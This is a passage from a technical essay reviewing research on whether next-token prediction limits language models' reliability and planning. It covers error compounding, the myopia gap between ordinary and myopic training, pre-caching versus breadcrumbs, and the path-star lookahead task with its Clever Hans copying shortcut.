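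The possibility of recovery matters more. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the objection formally but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Miranda proposes testing an alternative in which the model moves between being on track and off track. If it had a 1% chance per token of going off track and, say, a 5% chance per token of getting back on, it would be on track at token 200 with probability 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the related point that a text can drift away from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

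Experiments show that models can recover from errors in their reasoning, but not reliably. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in the written reasoning of models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Every model corrected some of them, including models not specially trained for reasoning, but all except DeepSeek's R1 performed noticeably worse than they did without the errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Appending the word "Wait" prompted many corrections.

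One likely reason is that finished text seldom shows writers correcting themselves. Recovering from a mistake also takes space. A proof can include "wait, that step is wrong" and still succeed, but a couplet is too short for that.

### When the length of the text does no harm

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic growth is a worst case for learners that minimise the number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues show that learners that minimise log loss can do much better. They prove that the expected shortfall in reward, compared with the expert, need not depend on the length of the task, under three main conditions:

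- Some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly.
- The range of possible models doesn't grow with length. Sharing parameters across positions, as transformers do, helps to ensure this.
- The total reward has a fixed maximum, like a single grade for a whole essay. If every sentence earned its own point, the possible loss would grow with the essay.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is at most 8R × ln(2N/δ)/n, where R is the maximum total reward, N is the number of candidate models, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a maximum total reward of 1, a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014, regardless of how many steps each demonstration has.

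The proof compares whole sequences. A learner and an expert who start in the same place see the same situations until they first choose differently, so the probability that they ever differ is the same whichever of them is in control. Training on the expert's sequences keeps that probability low. Human writers are less predictable than this expert, and for them the guarantee improves more slowly, with the square root of the number of demonstrations, but it still doesn't get worse as sequences get longer.

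Foster and colleagues' experiments support the theory for a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, where longer episodes did not increase the shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length in a small language task, where a transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the expert, because producing longer valid strings required a more complex network. Planned writing may well be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a longer argument has more points to resolve.

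### When no available model fits the data

A network of limited size may be unable to represent the distribution of all human writing. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case, which statisticians call misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the gap between human and generated texts with the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 2. If this distance is small, any method of grading texts from 0 to 1 will give human and generated texts similar average grades. They ask how much worse the trained model is than the best model of its kind.

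A model trained with log loss can be further from the truth than the best available model by a factor proportional to the length of the text, even with unlimited data. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no other way of fitting a model one position at a time can avoid this in the worst case, and they call the limit the next-token prediction barrier. A method that compares whole sequences keeps the factor constant, but it is impractical to compute. But the barrier theorem is most meaningful for models with separate parameters at every position, whereas transformers share parameters across positions. The example behind the theorem also uses a best model whose distance from the truth is very small and halves with each added token.

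Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example of a model with a single parameter, between 0 and 1, that is shared across all texts. The texts are strings of 10,000 zeros and ones (the argument works for other lengths too). In all but one text in 10,000, each digit is a fair coin flip. The rare text is all ones. When the parameter is 0, the model treats every digit as a fair flip, which is exactly right for the common texts. When it is 1, the model predicts a one with probability 0.73 in the rare text, but also with probability 0.5025 in all the others.

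If the aim is to generate texts that look right, the dial should stay at 0, where the model is wrong about only one text in 10,000. But the loss on that rare text adds up over its 10,000 digits. Turning the dial to 1 reduces this loss by 0.38 nats when averaged over all texts and adds only about 0.13 nats on the common texts, so log loss is lower at 1. The squared Hellinger distance, however, rises about 300-fold, from 0.0002 to about 0.06. The damage is still hard to see in any one text, which now has 5,025 ones on average instead of 5,000, because chance alone moves the count by about 50. A model trained on log loss can thus become less accurate on common texts in order to avoid very large losses on rare ones.

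Two results from 2026 narrow the problem. Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for a simple class of models that reduces the worst-case factor from the length of the text to its square root. They also prove, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method that must return a model from the class can do better in general. Xu and colleagues argue that the barrier depends on how the gap is measured, because the factor stays close to 1 under KL divergence, the measure used in training. They are right, but in the dial example even the lowest possible KL divergence is about 0.44 nats, and some 70% of it comes from a text that hardly ever occurs. The Hellinger distance is more informative for judging generated texts.

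### Failing to carry out a plan and failing to learn one

Every version of the compounding argument assumes a model that predicts the next token well after a correct beginning. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that such a model may have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues is a clear example, because the researchers supplied the plan word by word and the models still got the totals wrong. When a model fails this way, a program that checks each step and backtracks after an error can often recover the right answer.

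A model may instead never have learned to predict the token on which the plan depends. Suppose a 200-token answer begins with a choice among 1,000 options, only one of them right, and the rest follows mechanically. A model that guesses the first token and gets all the others right has an average error rate of about 0.005 per token, half the 0.01 in LeCun's example. Yet it produces the right answer about once in 1,000 attempts, while a model with a steady error rate of 0.01 does so about 130 times. A checking program could help the steady model by redoing about two tokens per answer. To help the guessing model, the program would have to try hundreds of openings, and it would then be doing the planning itself.

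The average loss hardly reveals the problem, since guessing among 1,000 options adds 6.9 nats at one token, which is only 0.035 nats per token when averaged over the whole answer. A better test is to give the model a correct beginning that stops just before the decisive token and measure the probability it assigns to the right choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models trained with teacher forcing can fail this test even on a path-finding task with a simple solution.

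## How errors on later words shape the processing of earlier ones

The chain rule of probability shows that next-token loss scores a whole text, but not how training changes the way a model processes each word. In a transformer, an error in predicting a late word also changes how the model learns to process much earlier words, because later positions use information from earlier ones through attention. Training can therefore teach a model to compute something at one position that only helps predict words at later ones.

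### How the gradient reaches earlier words

Suppose a model has read all but the last word of the couplet about the carrot and gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 nats. Training then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. This computation runs backward from the output through the last hidden state. That state drew on earlier ones through attention, including the one at "carrot", so the computation also reaches the state at "carrot" and the weights that produced it. After this update, the state at "carrot" may contain more information about animals that eat carrots, even though the model only had to predict "and" there.

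A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate the sources of the gradient, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, treat each position as if it had its own copy. Write w_i for the copy at position i and L_j for the loss on the model's prediction at position j. The gradient of the total loss is then

Σ over all pairs i ≤ j of ∂L_j / ∂w_i

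Each term measures how the loss at j would change if the weights changed at position i alone. Terms with i > j are zero, because no position can attend to a later one. The diagonal terms, with i = j, train the model to process each position in whatever way best predicts the next token. The off-diagonal terms, with i < j, train it to process each position in ways that help with later predictions, so they are the training signal for preparing ahead.

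Wu and colleagues measured the diagonal and off-diagonal parts at successive stages in the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The diagonal part was consistently larger, even though a 64-token text has only 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

### Thinking about the future and valuing it

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2023), distinguishes several things people could mean when they call next-token prediction "myopic", as they sometimes do. One is that the model does not think about the future at all. Next-token prediction gives no reason to expect this, because thinking about the future can help to predict the next token. For example, to predict the next move in the record of a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply. As with the word "like" in the carrot couplet, looking ahead lowers the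 loss on the very next token, so a diagonal term already rewards it.

Another meaning is that training optimises the model only for its accuracy on the next token, which is false of ordinary transformers because of the off-diagonal terms. janus expects models to give up some accuracy on the next token to improve their accuracy on later ones, and to use much of their computation at easy tokens to prepare for hard ones.

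In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the difference with a toy model. It reads a text x and predicts the next two tokens, z₁ and z₂, with three components:

- y = f(x), a shared internal representation of the text
- g₁(y), the prediction of z₁
- g₂(y, z₁), the prediction of z₂

Errors on z₁ train f and g₁, while errors on z₂ train f and g₂. Training therefore doesn't push g₁ to help predict z₂, though g₁ may still compute something about z₂ if that improves its prediction of z₁, as in the chess example. But f is trained to help with both predictions. Suppose y has room for only one of two facts, one of which would lower the loss on z₁ by 0.1 nats and the other the loss on z₂ by 0.7. Training on the total loss favours the second fact, even though z₁ is then harder to predict than it would be with the first.

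If y had room for both facts, f would involve no trade-off. Another commenter, David Krueger, asked whether the trade-off would remain in a model with unlimited capacity, and Oesterheld replied that the trade-off depends entirely on limited capacity. In a transformer, the hidden states correspond to y, and their size is fixed.

Preparation also involves guesswork. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* compares it to a computer chip starting on instructions that the program may not need. When the model processes "carrot", the next line could be about a rabbit or a recipe, and work on the wrong continuation is wasted.

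### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Information in an earlier hidden state can be useful at a later position even if training didn't put it there for that purpose. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why it is useful. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position i that is irrelevant to the next token but useful later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the computation that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later.

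It is often hard to tell which explanation applies. janus notes that language models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as they read the name. janus argues that this would be wasted computation if only the next word mattered, since that word is almost certainly "is". But the next word could also be "in", followed by "Paris", or a comma and a description. The model could be retrieving the location to predict these possibilities, in which case the information is a breadcrumb.

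Wu and colleagues separate the explanations with myopic training, which removes the off-diagonal terms from the gradient. The model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but an error at position j no longer changes how it computes the states before j. Any useful information it finds in those states must therefore be a breadcrumb.

A model with weights θ̃ is myopic if no other weights, used only at the current position while θ̃ processes the earlier ones, would predict the next token better on average over positions. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to such a model under mathematical conditions that real networks do not generally satisfy, including a loss surface with a single lowest point. They define the myopia gap as the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best unrestricted one. They estimate it by training one model with the myopic restriction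 and one without, then comparing their losses. A large gap means that good predictions on this data depend on pre-caching.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position n, a small transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right answer is xₙ itself. If it is on, the answer is

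sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easiest method is to compute sin(10xₙ) at position n, even though it is useless there, and add up the stored values at later positions. Otherwise, the model has to compute ten sines at once at the position where they are needed, which is much harder for a network with only two layers.

With p = 0.3, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.0030 and the myopic model 1.03, measured as the Huber loss, which suits numerical answers, divided by p. A model that always answered zero would score about 1.26, so the myopic model learned very little of the task. Probes confirmed the explanation. After the first layer, the ordinary model's hidden state at position n contained the sine of the number at that position but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it contained the earlier sines too.

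With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine. The ordinary model computed the sines anyway and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to prepare for later tokens even when most of that preparation goes unused.

More training would probably not have helped the myopic model. *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024) quotes a study author who reported that the myopic model's loss stayed flat throughout the run of 30 million sequences, while the ordinary model's loss was near zero for most of it.

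Multiplication gives a similar result with data that is less artificial. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. In another test, they limited the numbers to five digits but padded them with zeros to a length of ten. Padding zeros are easy to predict, so an ordinary network can use those positions for the multiplication. The longer padding improved the ordinary network's accuracy, but the myopic network's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% on pairs of five-digit numbers.

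### What GPT-2 prepares in ordinary text

To see how much pre-caching natural language requires, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens from a collection of web text. They compared four versions:

| Version | Log loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

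The myopic model's loss is 3.40 nats per token and the ordinary model's is 3.28, so the myopia gap is 0.12 nats per token. On average, the myopic model gives the right token a probability about 11% lower than the ordinary model does. It does better at the start of a text, where it can devote all its computation to the next token, but soon falls behind as there is more earlier text to draw on.

Compared with a version that cannot see earlier tokens, a model that can see them has a loss 2.05 nats lower with ordinary training and 1.93 nats lower with myopic training. Breadcrumbs, information that the model never prepared for later use, therefore provide 94% of the benefit.

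Comparing the locally myopic model with the ordinary one shows how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the next one. The locally myopic model is a separate model trained at each position only to predict the next token, and it reads its earlier hidden states from the trained ordinary model, whose weights are frozen. It therefore benefits from the ordinary model's preparation without doing any itself. Its loss is only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, so preparation evidently reduces the ordinary model's next-token accuracy very little.

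Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 does with ordinary text. They are right about the proportions, but comparison with a model that sees only one token makes almost any other effect look small. By the earlier estimate, knowing every noun before its "a" or "an" would lower the loss by at most about 0.005 nats per word. The myopia gap is more than twenty times as large, so even this small model was preparing something useful. The fact that preparation takes little away from predicting the current token isn't evidence against it, because a model with spare capacity on easy tokens can prepare without making those predictions worse.

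*Distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* quotes the same author as saying that training both versions for the same number of steps was the fairest comparison they could find. Any unfairness should disadvantage the myopic model, so the true gap would be even smaller.

### Whether preparation grows with scale

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the myopia gap widened as the models grew, and the larger myopic models also fell further behind on various language benchmarks. The researchers conclude that pre-caching is not negligible in the larger models.

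These runs are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 ones. They were too short to train the larger models from scratch, so the researchers started from finished Pythia models and trained each one further on 10 million passages, with or without the off-diagonal terms. The myopic versions therefore began with whatever preparation ordinary training had taught them, and the gap partly reflects how quickly they lost it. The largest model also went through eight times as many updates as the smallest, because it processed 64 passages per update instead of 512, and this could account for some of the growth in the gap.

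Earlier experiments point in the same direction. janus and colleagues at the company Conjecture trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. Myopic training reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The post contains no quantitative results and describes the work as informal, preliminary, and not strong evidence.

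There is also indirect evidence from a much larger model. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition math problems without written reasoning. It got 45% right when it answered immediately and 51% when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3" before its answer. Earlier studies found no such benefit in models released before 2024. Opus 4.5 seems to have used the filler positions to work on the problem, as the ordinary network did with the padding zeros. However, it has had extensive post-training, so the ability may not come from next-token prediction on human text.

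Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a much larger gap in a tiny model. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, they trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76 nats. This doesn't fit a simple rule that small models prepare little for later words.

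A technical difference may explain much of it. Attention uses two sets of weights to convert each earlier hidden state into the vectors that later positions read. Wu and colleagues let errors at later positions train these weights, so their myopic model can learn which information to read from earlier hidden states. Rofin and colleagues also block this training signal, which impairs their myopic model more.

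Both studies trained on passages of 64 tokens, long enough for a couplet but much too short for a legal brief. Such short passages may understate the value of preparation, because longer texts offer more chances to reuse earlier work and the GPT-2 gap widened even within 64 tokens. Larger experiments would take a lot of compute because they require training a second model with myopic gradients, so Rofin and colleagues examined an already trained model when they moved on to a larger one.

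### What models prepare

A model can pre-cache information without planning what to write, as one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks shows. The model reads ten random letters from an alphabet of three, then has to predict the letter that most often followed "A". A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking each letter that comes right after an "A" and then counting the marked letters. The marks don't help to predict the next random letter, so the model has to make them before they are useful. Ordinary models learned the task almost perfectly, while myopic ones reached only 76% accuracy.

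Rofin and colleagues describe a third way for useful information to appear early, which they call circuit sharing. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, something it learns to compute at a late position, where it helps predict the next token, will often appear at earlier positions too. They found this in a model trained on random games of Othello, a board game. The model's hidden states encoded the contents of squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, though less accurately than squares that did. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing had helped the model learn about these squares. So when a probe finds information about the future that is useless for the next token, the model may not have computed it to prepare for later tokens.

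In the children's stories, the tiny model learned parts of speech and simple grammar about equally well with and without pre-caching. The exception was a feature that tracked how far into the story a token was. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than the immediate next-token signal did. Tracking how close a story is to its end would be useful for planning one, although here it only helps with prediction.

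Rofin and colleagues also studied a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They switched off about 14,600 internal features one at a time and compared each one's effect on the next prediction with its effect on predictions over the following ten or so tokens. The features with the most delayed effects mostly concerned computer code and other formal text, such as class and method definitions. This makes sense because a program's structure determines what can appear many tokens later.

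Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple linear map to predict upcoming tokens, up to five ahead, from Gemma's hidden states. If the model stored future words through pre-caching, the map should rely on features with delayed effects, but it relied more on features with immediate effects. They call this strong evidence that future tokens can be read from hidden states because of breadcrumbs, not implicit planning. It is good evidence about what such maps detect, but a plan for a paragraph might concern a topic or a conclusion rather than a particular word five tokens away, and a linear map trained to predict individual tokens could miss it.

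How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's computation before each output mostly carried information about the next few tokens on grammar tasks, but carried more about distant tokens on path-finding tasks that required looking further ahead.

### Preparing information and choosing words

The myopia gap measures preparation, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for planning. A myopic model could plan a rhyme if it had enough layers to find one after reading "His hunger was", since the rhyme helps to predict the next word. The off-diagonal terms let the model start looking for rhymes earlier, for example at the line break, and have candidates ready. They would also train it to mark letters that follow an "A", which is preparation but not planning.

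The off-diagonal terms also don't teach a model to choose a word because of what it makes possible later. Under teacher forcing, the next word in the context always comes from the human writer. The loss on "rabbit" can change the hidden state at "carrot", but it doesn't reward the model for writing "starving" to set up "rabbit".

Oesterheld illustrates this with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose g₁ must predict the tenth number, 55, and g₂ the eleventh, 89, which g₂ is too weak to compute from scratch. If g₁ output 55.0000000000034, it would pass on the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, and g₂ would only have to add 34 and 55. Training doesn't teach this trick, because g₂ always receives the true 55 and errors on the eleventh number never affect g₁'s training. Janus calls such training consequence-blind.

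A model can still learn to write "starving" before "rabbit" because poets do. If a representation of "rabbit" causes the model to predict "starving", the model meets the backward half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning. The training signal then comes from predicting the poet's word "starving", and the model has to learn from finished poems which later word the poet was preparing for.

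## How training on correct prefixes can keep a model from learning to look ahead

The loss on a late word can train a model to prepare for that word only while the model still predicts it badly. Under teacher forcing, the true tokens just before a late word are sometimes enough to predict it. The loss on that word then falls to almost zero and stops influencing how the model processes earlier positions. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this can stop a model from learning to plan even when the plan is simple and training data is unlimited. They designed a small puzzle, the path-star task, to demonstrate this.

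### The path-star task

In the puzzle, several paths of equal length leave one node and never meet again. For example, three paths might leave node 7:

```
7 → 12 → 3 → 40 → 25
7 → 31 → 18 → 9 → 66
7 → 54 → 2 → 77 → 11
```

The model doesn't get this picture. It gets a list of the connections, called edges, in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

```
18→9, 7→54, 40→25, 2→77, 7→12, 9→66,
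31→18, 77→11, 12→3, 7→31, 54→2, 3→40
start 7, goal 66
```

The right answer is 7, 31, 18, 9, 66. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model has to learn a method rather than remember that 31 leads to 66.

The easy method is to work backward from 66. The only edge into 66 comes from 9, the only edge into 9 comes from 18, and the only edge into 18 comes from 31. Since 31 is next to the start, the path must go to 31 first. Working forward is harder because the three edges that leave 7 look equally good until the paths end. Either way, the model has to work out later nodes before it can write the first one, which makes this a lookahead task.

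Teacher forcing splits the answer into four separate predictions:

| Nodes shown | Node to predict | Easiest way to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 31 | Trace the path back from 66 |
| 7, 31 | 18 | Copy it from the edge 31→18 |
| 7, 31, 18 | 9 | Copy it from the edge 18→9 |
| 7, 31, 18, 9 | 66 | Copy it from the edge 9→66, or from the goal |

Only the first prediction requires lookahead. For the others, the model can find the edge that starts at the node it has just seen and copy the node at the other end.

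### The shortcut and what it leaves to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans had learned to stop tapping when his trainer gave an involuntary cue, and he got the answers wrong when the trainer was away. The model likewise relies on the true previous node, which nobody supplies when it writes a path by itself.

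They describe a failure in two stages. First, the model learns to copy, because a single look-up is very easy for a transformer to learn. More data doesn't prevent this, since copying works in every puzzle. Second, once the model predicts the later nodes perfectly by copying, those nodes produce no loss from which it could learn how a path leads back from its goal.

In the second stage, only the first node is left to learn. The model soon learns to name one of the start's three neighbours at random, for a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. To do better, it has to make three correct look-ups in a row. Suppose that for each look-up it could learn any rule of the form "find the edge that ends in the current node, then take the number k places before that end". With k = 1, the rule correctly leads from 66 to 9, but with k = 2 it leads to 12, which is on another path. If the first look-up goes wrong,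 learning the right rule for the other two doesn't help, because they start from the wrong node.

The loss on the first node is therefore all or nothing. If C is the set of rules the model could learn for each look-up and the solution needs l look-ups, there are |C|^l combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that finding the right one takes time at least proportional to this number. With ten rules, three look-ups give 1,000 combinations and ten look-ups give 10 billion.

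The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The rules are discrete, so a rule can't be nearly right and earn partial credit.
- One wrong rule ruins the answer in almost every puzzle.
- The model hasn't already learned to find paths from earlier training with worked steps.
- The puzzles are too large for the model to memorise every arrangement of edges.
- The model has no tendency to use the same rule at every step.

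The last assumption is doubtful here because the puzzle repeats one kind of look-up. A model that applied the same rule at every step would have only ten possibilities to try, however long the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan list this exception and describe their argument as conceptual and empirical rather than formally proved. The estimate gives a reason to expect the first node to be hard, but only experiments can show how hard.

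### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch (GPT-Mini), a transformer already pretrained on web text (GPT-2 large), and a recurrent model without attention (Mamba). They used 200,000 puzzles per experiment, with the same number and length of paths in training and testing. They trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, in case the ability emerged late.

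When there were d paths, the models found the right one about 1/d of the time, which is no better than guessing. The results for GPT-2 large on paths of five nodes were typical:

| GPT-2 large | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right path after ordinary training | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Follows a wrong path to its end | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Right first node when trained on that node alone | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
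| Right path when written in reverse | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

For the second row, the researchers gave the model a random neighbour of the start and let it continue. In the example above, a model that copies would continue 7, 54 with 2, 77, 11, even though the goal is 66. The trained models did this almost every time, except on puzzles with 20 paths, where they couldn't fit even the training data.

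The shortcut does harm because the model learns to copy the later nodes, when it could have learned from them how to find the first. The third row helps to show this, since removing the later nodes from training should have fixed the problem if learning to copy had damaged the model. It didn't, because the first node is hard to learn by itself.

The last row shows that the models can perform every step. When the path is written from the goal to the start, a model can find each node with one look-up from the node before it. GPT-2 large also solved four of six kinds of puzzle in the normal order when it was trained with the correct path hidden, so that it had to predict every node from the puzzle alone.

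These models could carry out a plan but failed to learn one. GPT-Mini followed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any errors once it had the right first node.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two paths. Accuracy with ordinary next-token training stayed at 50%, however much data they used. They then designed a puzzle in which the paths branch again at every step, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Next-token training began to work on this puzzle, and it improved with more data and larger models. This is good evidence that the shortcut is part of the problem, because the branching puzzle seems more complicated in every other respect.

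### Small changes that let ordinary training succeed

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, accepts that models learn the shortcut but denies that next-token prediction is the cause. Frydenlund had already shown in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that transformers can represent a solution, which left open whether they could learn one through training.

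Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers on up to 100 million puzzles, all newly generated. The original task stayed out of reach even with only nine nodes. Frydenlund then altered the task in various ways, with five training runs for each size of puzzle, and counted a run as successful if its accuracy passed 95%. Each of these changes produced successful runs on at least the smaller puzzles:

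- Listing each path's edges in their proper order, though still mixed in with the edges of other paths. This helps because a transformer can only look back at earlier positions.
- Hiding or replacing some of the true earlier nodes during training, so that the model can't always copy.
- Training on paths with side branches, then testing on plain ones.
- Choosing any node on the path as the goal in training, instead of always the last.
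- Mixing paths of different lengths.

The last two changes leave the shortcut fully available, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. They add easier versions of the same problem. If the goal in the example is 18 instead of 66, the model needs only one look-up to find 31, and if the goal is 9, it needs two. The model can lower its loss by learning one look-up, then extend the method to two and three. Frydenlund concludes that models learn this kind of search when training lets them break it into smaller parts, which the original task prevents.

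In another experiment, the models listed the first and last node of every path before answering. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The models could often name one end of a path but couldn't connect it to the other, even though this involves no choice between paths. Frydenlund infers that the models struggle to rebuild a path from scattered edges, not to plan. But in this puzzle, a solver decides where to start by tracing a path back from the goal, so a model that can't rebuild paths can't plan either.

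None of the changes kept working as paths became longer and more numerous. When Frydenlund went back to Bachmann and Nagarajan's setup, with a fixed set of training puzzles, varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs. The experiments show that models can learn the task from next-token training, but not that they learn it easily.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment also differed from real pre-training in computing the loss only on the answer, not on every token of a document. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the list of edges as well as the path, on up to 50 million different puzzles. Accuracy passed 95% in most settings. Models trained on the same number of puzzles with a loss on the path alone failed. Trainin and colleagues suggest that predicting the edges makes a model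 represent the structure of the graph, though they can't yet explain exactly how this helps.

Accuracy in their runs rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. They think the models learned single steps at the first jump and used them to learn lookahead by the second. If so, the single-step knowledge behind the shortcut also helped the models learn the solution. But learning lookahead took far more than the 200,000 puzzles in the original study, and the number needed rose steeply as the graphs grew. The models still failed on some graphs after 50 million examples.

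### How many steps ahead

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far ahead models can learn to look without easier versions of the problem to learn from. They trained each model to predict only the first node, on paths of a single length. A small transformer trained from scratch learned the task when paths had three edges but failed when they had four, the length of the five-node paths in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. Adding layers didn't help.

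Much larger models did only a little better. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B learned paths of up to five edges after further training on the puzzle. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so they gave it solved examples in the prompt and switched off its written reasoning, and it solved paths of up to seven edges. These figures are generous, because a model was counted as succeeding at a given length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of paths.

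In the same study, learning the method was harder than using it. Large models trained on paths of six, seven or eight edges never did better than guessing, but models trained on shorter paths could solve some of these lengths in testing, up to eight edges for the best of them. When the models wrote the path backward before answering, they solved puzzles of 20 edges after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long searches, learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing anything down.

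Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about combinations predicts the sharp limit on length when the signal is all-or-nothing. The success with mixed lengths supports Frydenlund's view that the models fail because they lack easier practice.

Human writing contains plans of many lengths, so it resembles the mixture of path lengths more than the puzzle with one fixed length. A writer looks ahead one word to choose between "a" and "an", about half a line to set up a rhyme such as "rabbit", and many pages to build a legal argument. But a long path in the puzzle only repeats the look-up used in a short one, whereas it is much less clear that choosing between "a" and "an" gives a model practice at constructing arguments.

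### A graph the model already knows

In all these experiments, the prompt describes a new graph for each puzzle. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead had models memorise one very large graph in their weights. The models trained on single edges in both directions and on complete paths to some of the goals. Each prompt contained only a goal, and the models were tested on goals whose complete paths had never appeared in training.

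Ordinary next-token training now succeeded on paths of six to ten edges. In the hardest version, the researchers computed the loss only on the first node of each path. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the models still predicted the first node for unseen goals far better than chance, with accuracy as high as 100%. This should have been nearly impossible if the model had to find the right combination of up to ten look-ups from an all-or-nothing signal.

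This was possible because of how the models stored the graph. Each node has an embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training moved the embeddings of nodes on the same path closer together. To find the first node after the start, a model can pick the neighbour whose embedding is closest to the goal's, which takes one step however long the path is. A model that left the embeddings random and stored the edges in a separate table would need one look-up per edge. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that they couldn't move, the models failed to learn the task.

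The embeddings moved together even when the models trained only on single edges, never on paths. Learning many small facts can therefore give a model some of what it needs for lookahead before it trains on anything that requires looking ahead.

Much of the knowledge that writers plan with is fixed in this way. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" in every poem, and people associate rabbits with carrots whatever the story. A model that has learned these associations from millions of texts may need very few steps to find a good rhyme for the couplet. But the facts of a legal case are new in each brief and appear only in the prompt, like the edges in the original puzzle. If the comparison holds for natural language, models should learn to plan with common knowledge more easily than with the details of a new situation. So far the evidence comes only from artificial graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues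 note that results on similar reasoning in natural language have been mixed.

### Whether stories resemble the puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects stories. In their example, two friends, Alex and Bob, are trying to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex, fails, and loses the fight that follows. As he dies, Bob confesses that he was a double agent who had to obey the king's order to attack but failed on purpose. He then tells Alex secrets that help Alex win.

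The author must have thought of Bob's secret before writing the attack. But a model in training is given the attack and the start of the confession before it has to predict the explanation, so it can work out the explanation by simple deduction, much as it can copy the later nodes. Nothing before the attack explains it, so the model learns to treat the attack as arbitrary. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to write random twists and then force contrived resolutions onto them, no matter how many stories it was trained on.

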